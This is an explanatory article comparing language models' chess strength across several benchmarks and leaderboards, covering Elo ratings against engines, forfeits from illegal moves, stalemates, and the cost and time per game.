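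Reasoning models play much better, and o3 at its medium setting won all 48 of its games. Other reasoning models often gain a large advantage but then fail to give checkmate. At its low setting, o4-mini drew 18% of its games by stalemate, and another 28% reached the move limit. Stalemate means that the player to move has no legal move but isn't in check, and it typically happens when the stronger side is careless. At the high setting, o4-mini's stalemates fell to 5% and no game reached the limit.

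### What an Elo of 758 means

To measure stronger models, Kolasani and colleagues had them play Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable skill. They rate level 1 at about 250 Elo on Chess.com and add 125 points for each level above it. A model's rating is the Elo at which its expected total score equals its actual total score, plus 35 points because it always played Black.

The best model rated this way was o3 at its low setting, with a rating of 758. That is somewhat higher than the 611 of the average Chess.com user, and many of the site's users are beginners. On the same scale, the random player is rated −122 and Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, is rated 2839.

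A single rating describes its results poorly, however. The third column shows the scores that a rating of 758 predicts after removing the correction for colour:

| Dragon 1 level | Engine's Elo | Expected score | Actual score of o3 (low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 94% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 375 | 88% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 500 | 78% | 75.8% |
| 4 | 625 | 64% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 750 | 46% | 71.9% |
| 10 | 1375 | 2% | 3.0% |

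The model's score fell by only 10 points from level 1 to level 5, when it should have halved. Its games at level 1 alone would give it a rating of about 550, and its games at level 5 alone about 950. It played 32 or 33 games at each level, so chance doesn't easily explain the difference.

The engine's levels were rated for games against people, and perhaps they differ less in strength against a language model. Forfeits are a less likely explanation. A steady share of them could produce this pattern by limiting the score even against the weakest engine, but o3 (low) had no instruction-following errors in 41 games against the random player.

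### ChessArena and the human amateur

Liu and colleagues had language models play Maia-1100, an engine designed to play like a human amateur. It is rated about 1600 on Lichess, which they describe as roughly average for human players. No language model beat it, even though most were given a list of legal moves.

A few models were rated below the random player, mainly because they forfeited games through illegal or unreadable moves. The random player always plays legal moves, so it can outrank a model that would play better if it could finish its games. Nearly all models played poorly in full games when they had to move without writing out their reasoning.

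These ratings can't be compared with those in LLM Chess. In ChessArena, every player starts at 1500, and the random player finished at 1524. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking reached 1830 with the list. Its 306-point lead over the random player predicts a score of 85% against it. In LLM Chess, o3 (low) leads the random player by 880 points.

### Game Arena's relative scale

Game Arena's chess ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that best explain the results of all the games together. Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the lowest-rated model to zero. These are the ratings from both of their tournaments:

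| Model | Normal start | 95% interval | Popular openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1217–1428 | 1253 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1205–1405 | 1263 |
| o3 | 1009 | 928–1107 | 934 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 849–1018 | 889 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 701–868 | 739 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 556–725 | 635 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 425–603 | 484 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 163–323 | 252 |
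| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 124–277 | 228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 50–211 | 102 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | set to zero | 0 |

The ratings in Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' tables are all on a relative scale. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rating of 1325 means that it should score about 90% against GPT-5.2, which is rated 392 points lower, not that it plays like a person rated 1325. To link this scale to an outside one, they describe matches against several levels of Stockfish, whose strength they take from CCRL, a rating list for chess engines. They warn that the link is less reliable outside the range of those levels.

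Forfeits count as losses, so these ratings combine legality and skill, but most of the 1,325-point gap between the top and bottom of the table must come from the quality of legal moves. Forfeiting 6% of games, the earlier estimate for a model that fails on a fifth of its attempts, lowers a model's rating by 21 points against an equal opponent. Even forfeiting half of all games would lower it by only 191.

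Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* presents the two Gemini 3 models' lead as a significant improvement over the Gemini 2.5 generation. Google runs the platform and makes the models, so independent results are useful.

### The newest models

*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* provides such results, including some for models released in November 2026. The models play one another and several engines with fixed ratings: a random player (400), Maia-1100 (1628) and the stronger Maia-1900 (1816). They see the position and the earlier moves, but not a list of legal moves. They get one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game.

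| Model (reasoning setting) | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal on first attempt | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% | $0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% | $3.95 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | 2025 | 1902–2148 | 36 | 99.8% | $0.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% | at least $1.58 |
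| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% | about $2.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 1072 | 882–1261 | 62 | 99.7% | $1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 501 | 359–643 | 55 | 96.8% | at least $4.20 |

The intervals of the first four models lie above both versions of Maia, so Liu and colleagues' finding that no language model can beat Maia-1100 no longer holds for the best models. These now play as well as a good club player. The order at the top is uncertain because several of these models have played fewer than 20 games.

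The leaderboard also supports Game Arena's ranking. Gemini 3 Pro Preview is again ahead of o3, followed by GPT-5.2 and, slightly further down, Claude Opus 4.5. But Gemini 3 Pro Preview leads GPT-5.2 by 891 points here when both use their high settings, more than twice its lead in Game Arena.

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the early exception from 2023, is still the highest-rated model without reasoning training. It is about as strong as Maia-1100 and is rated hundreds of points above GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 makes legal moves just as often.

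Models that often make illegal moves nearly always have low ratings. The leaderboard lists 136 combinations of model and setting. Of these, 70 are rated below the random player, and none of those 70 made legal moves more than 97.2% of the time. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 without reasoning has a rating of 303 after 202 games, with 95.0% legal moves. Under such strict rules, removing illegal moves could help these models a great deal, but it would do almost nothing for GPT-5.2, which would have to choose better moves to improve.

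### Tokens, money and time

The results for o4-mini in LLM Chess show what better moves can cost. It made no instruction-following errors against the random player at any setting, so the differences in its score come from skill alone:

| Setting of o4-mini | Tokens per move | Cost per game | Score against the random player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 680 | $0.53 | 70.9% |
| Medium | 2,156 | $1.11 | 84.3% |
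| High | 5,695 | $2.71 | 96.1% |

Kolasani and colleagues also tried using tokens to generate several proposals at once. Three or five copies of o4-mini at the low setting each suggested a reply, and a copy at the medium setting wrote the final one. Against Dragon 1, this worked about as well as the medium setting alone, and five proposals did slightly worse than three.

Across models, price is a poor predictor of playing strength. In LLM Chess, o1-preview cost $22.56 per game and scored 68.3% against the random player, a lower score than o4-mini achieved at its low setting. On the newer leaderboard, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting costs at least 40 times as much per game as Gemini 4 Argon at medium but is rated about 1,500 points lower.

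Cost per game can also make an unreliable model look cheap. Kolasani and colleagues point out that some models cost little because their games ended early. Helping such a model finish its games will raise its cost per game even if each move costs the same. Cost per move is the fairer comparison. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chart it for chess and poker, and the models that offer the best value differ between the two games.

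Few published studies measure how long models take to reply. In LLM Chess, the main evidence is how often OpenAI's reasoning models exceeded the limit of ten minutes per reply. Timeouts ended 8 of 30 games that o4-mini played at its high setting against level 2 of Dragon 1. They still ended 7 of 29 games with a 20-minute limit and 4 of 6 with a one-hour limit. Kolasani and colleagues suspect that certain positions cause the model to fail, much as other positions cause weaker models to invent moves. If so, a longer limit won't help, and the model loses the game without making an illegal move.
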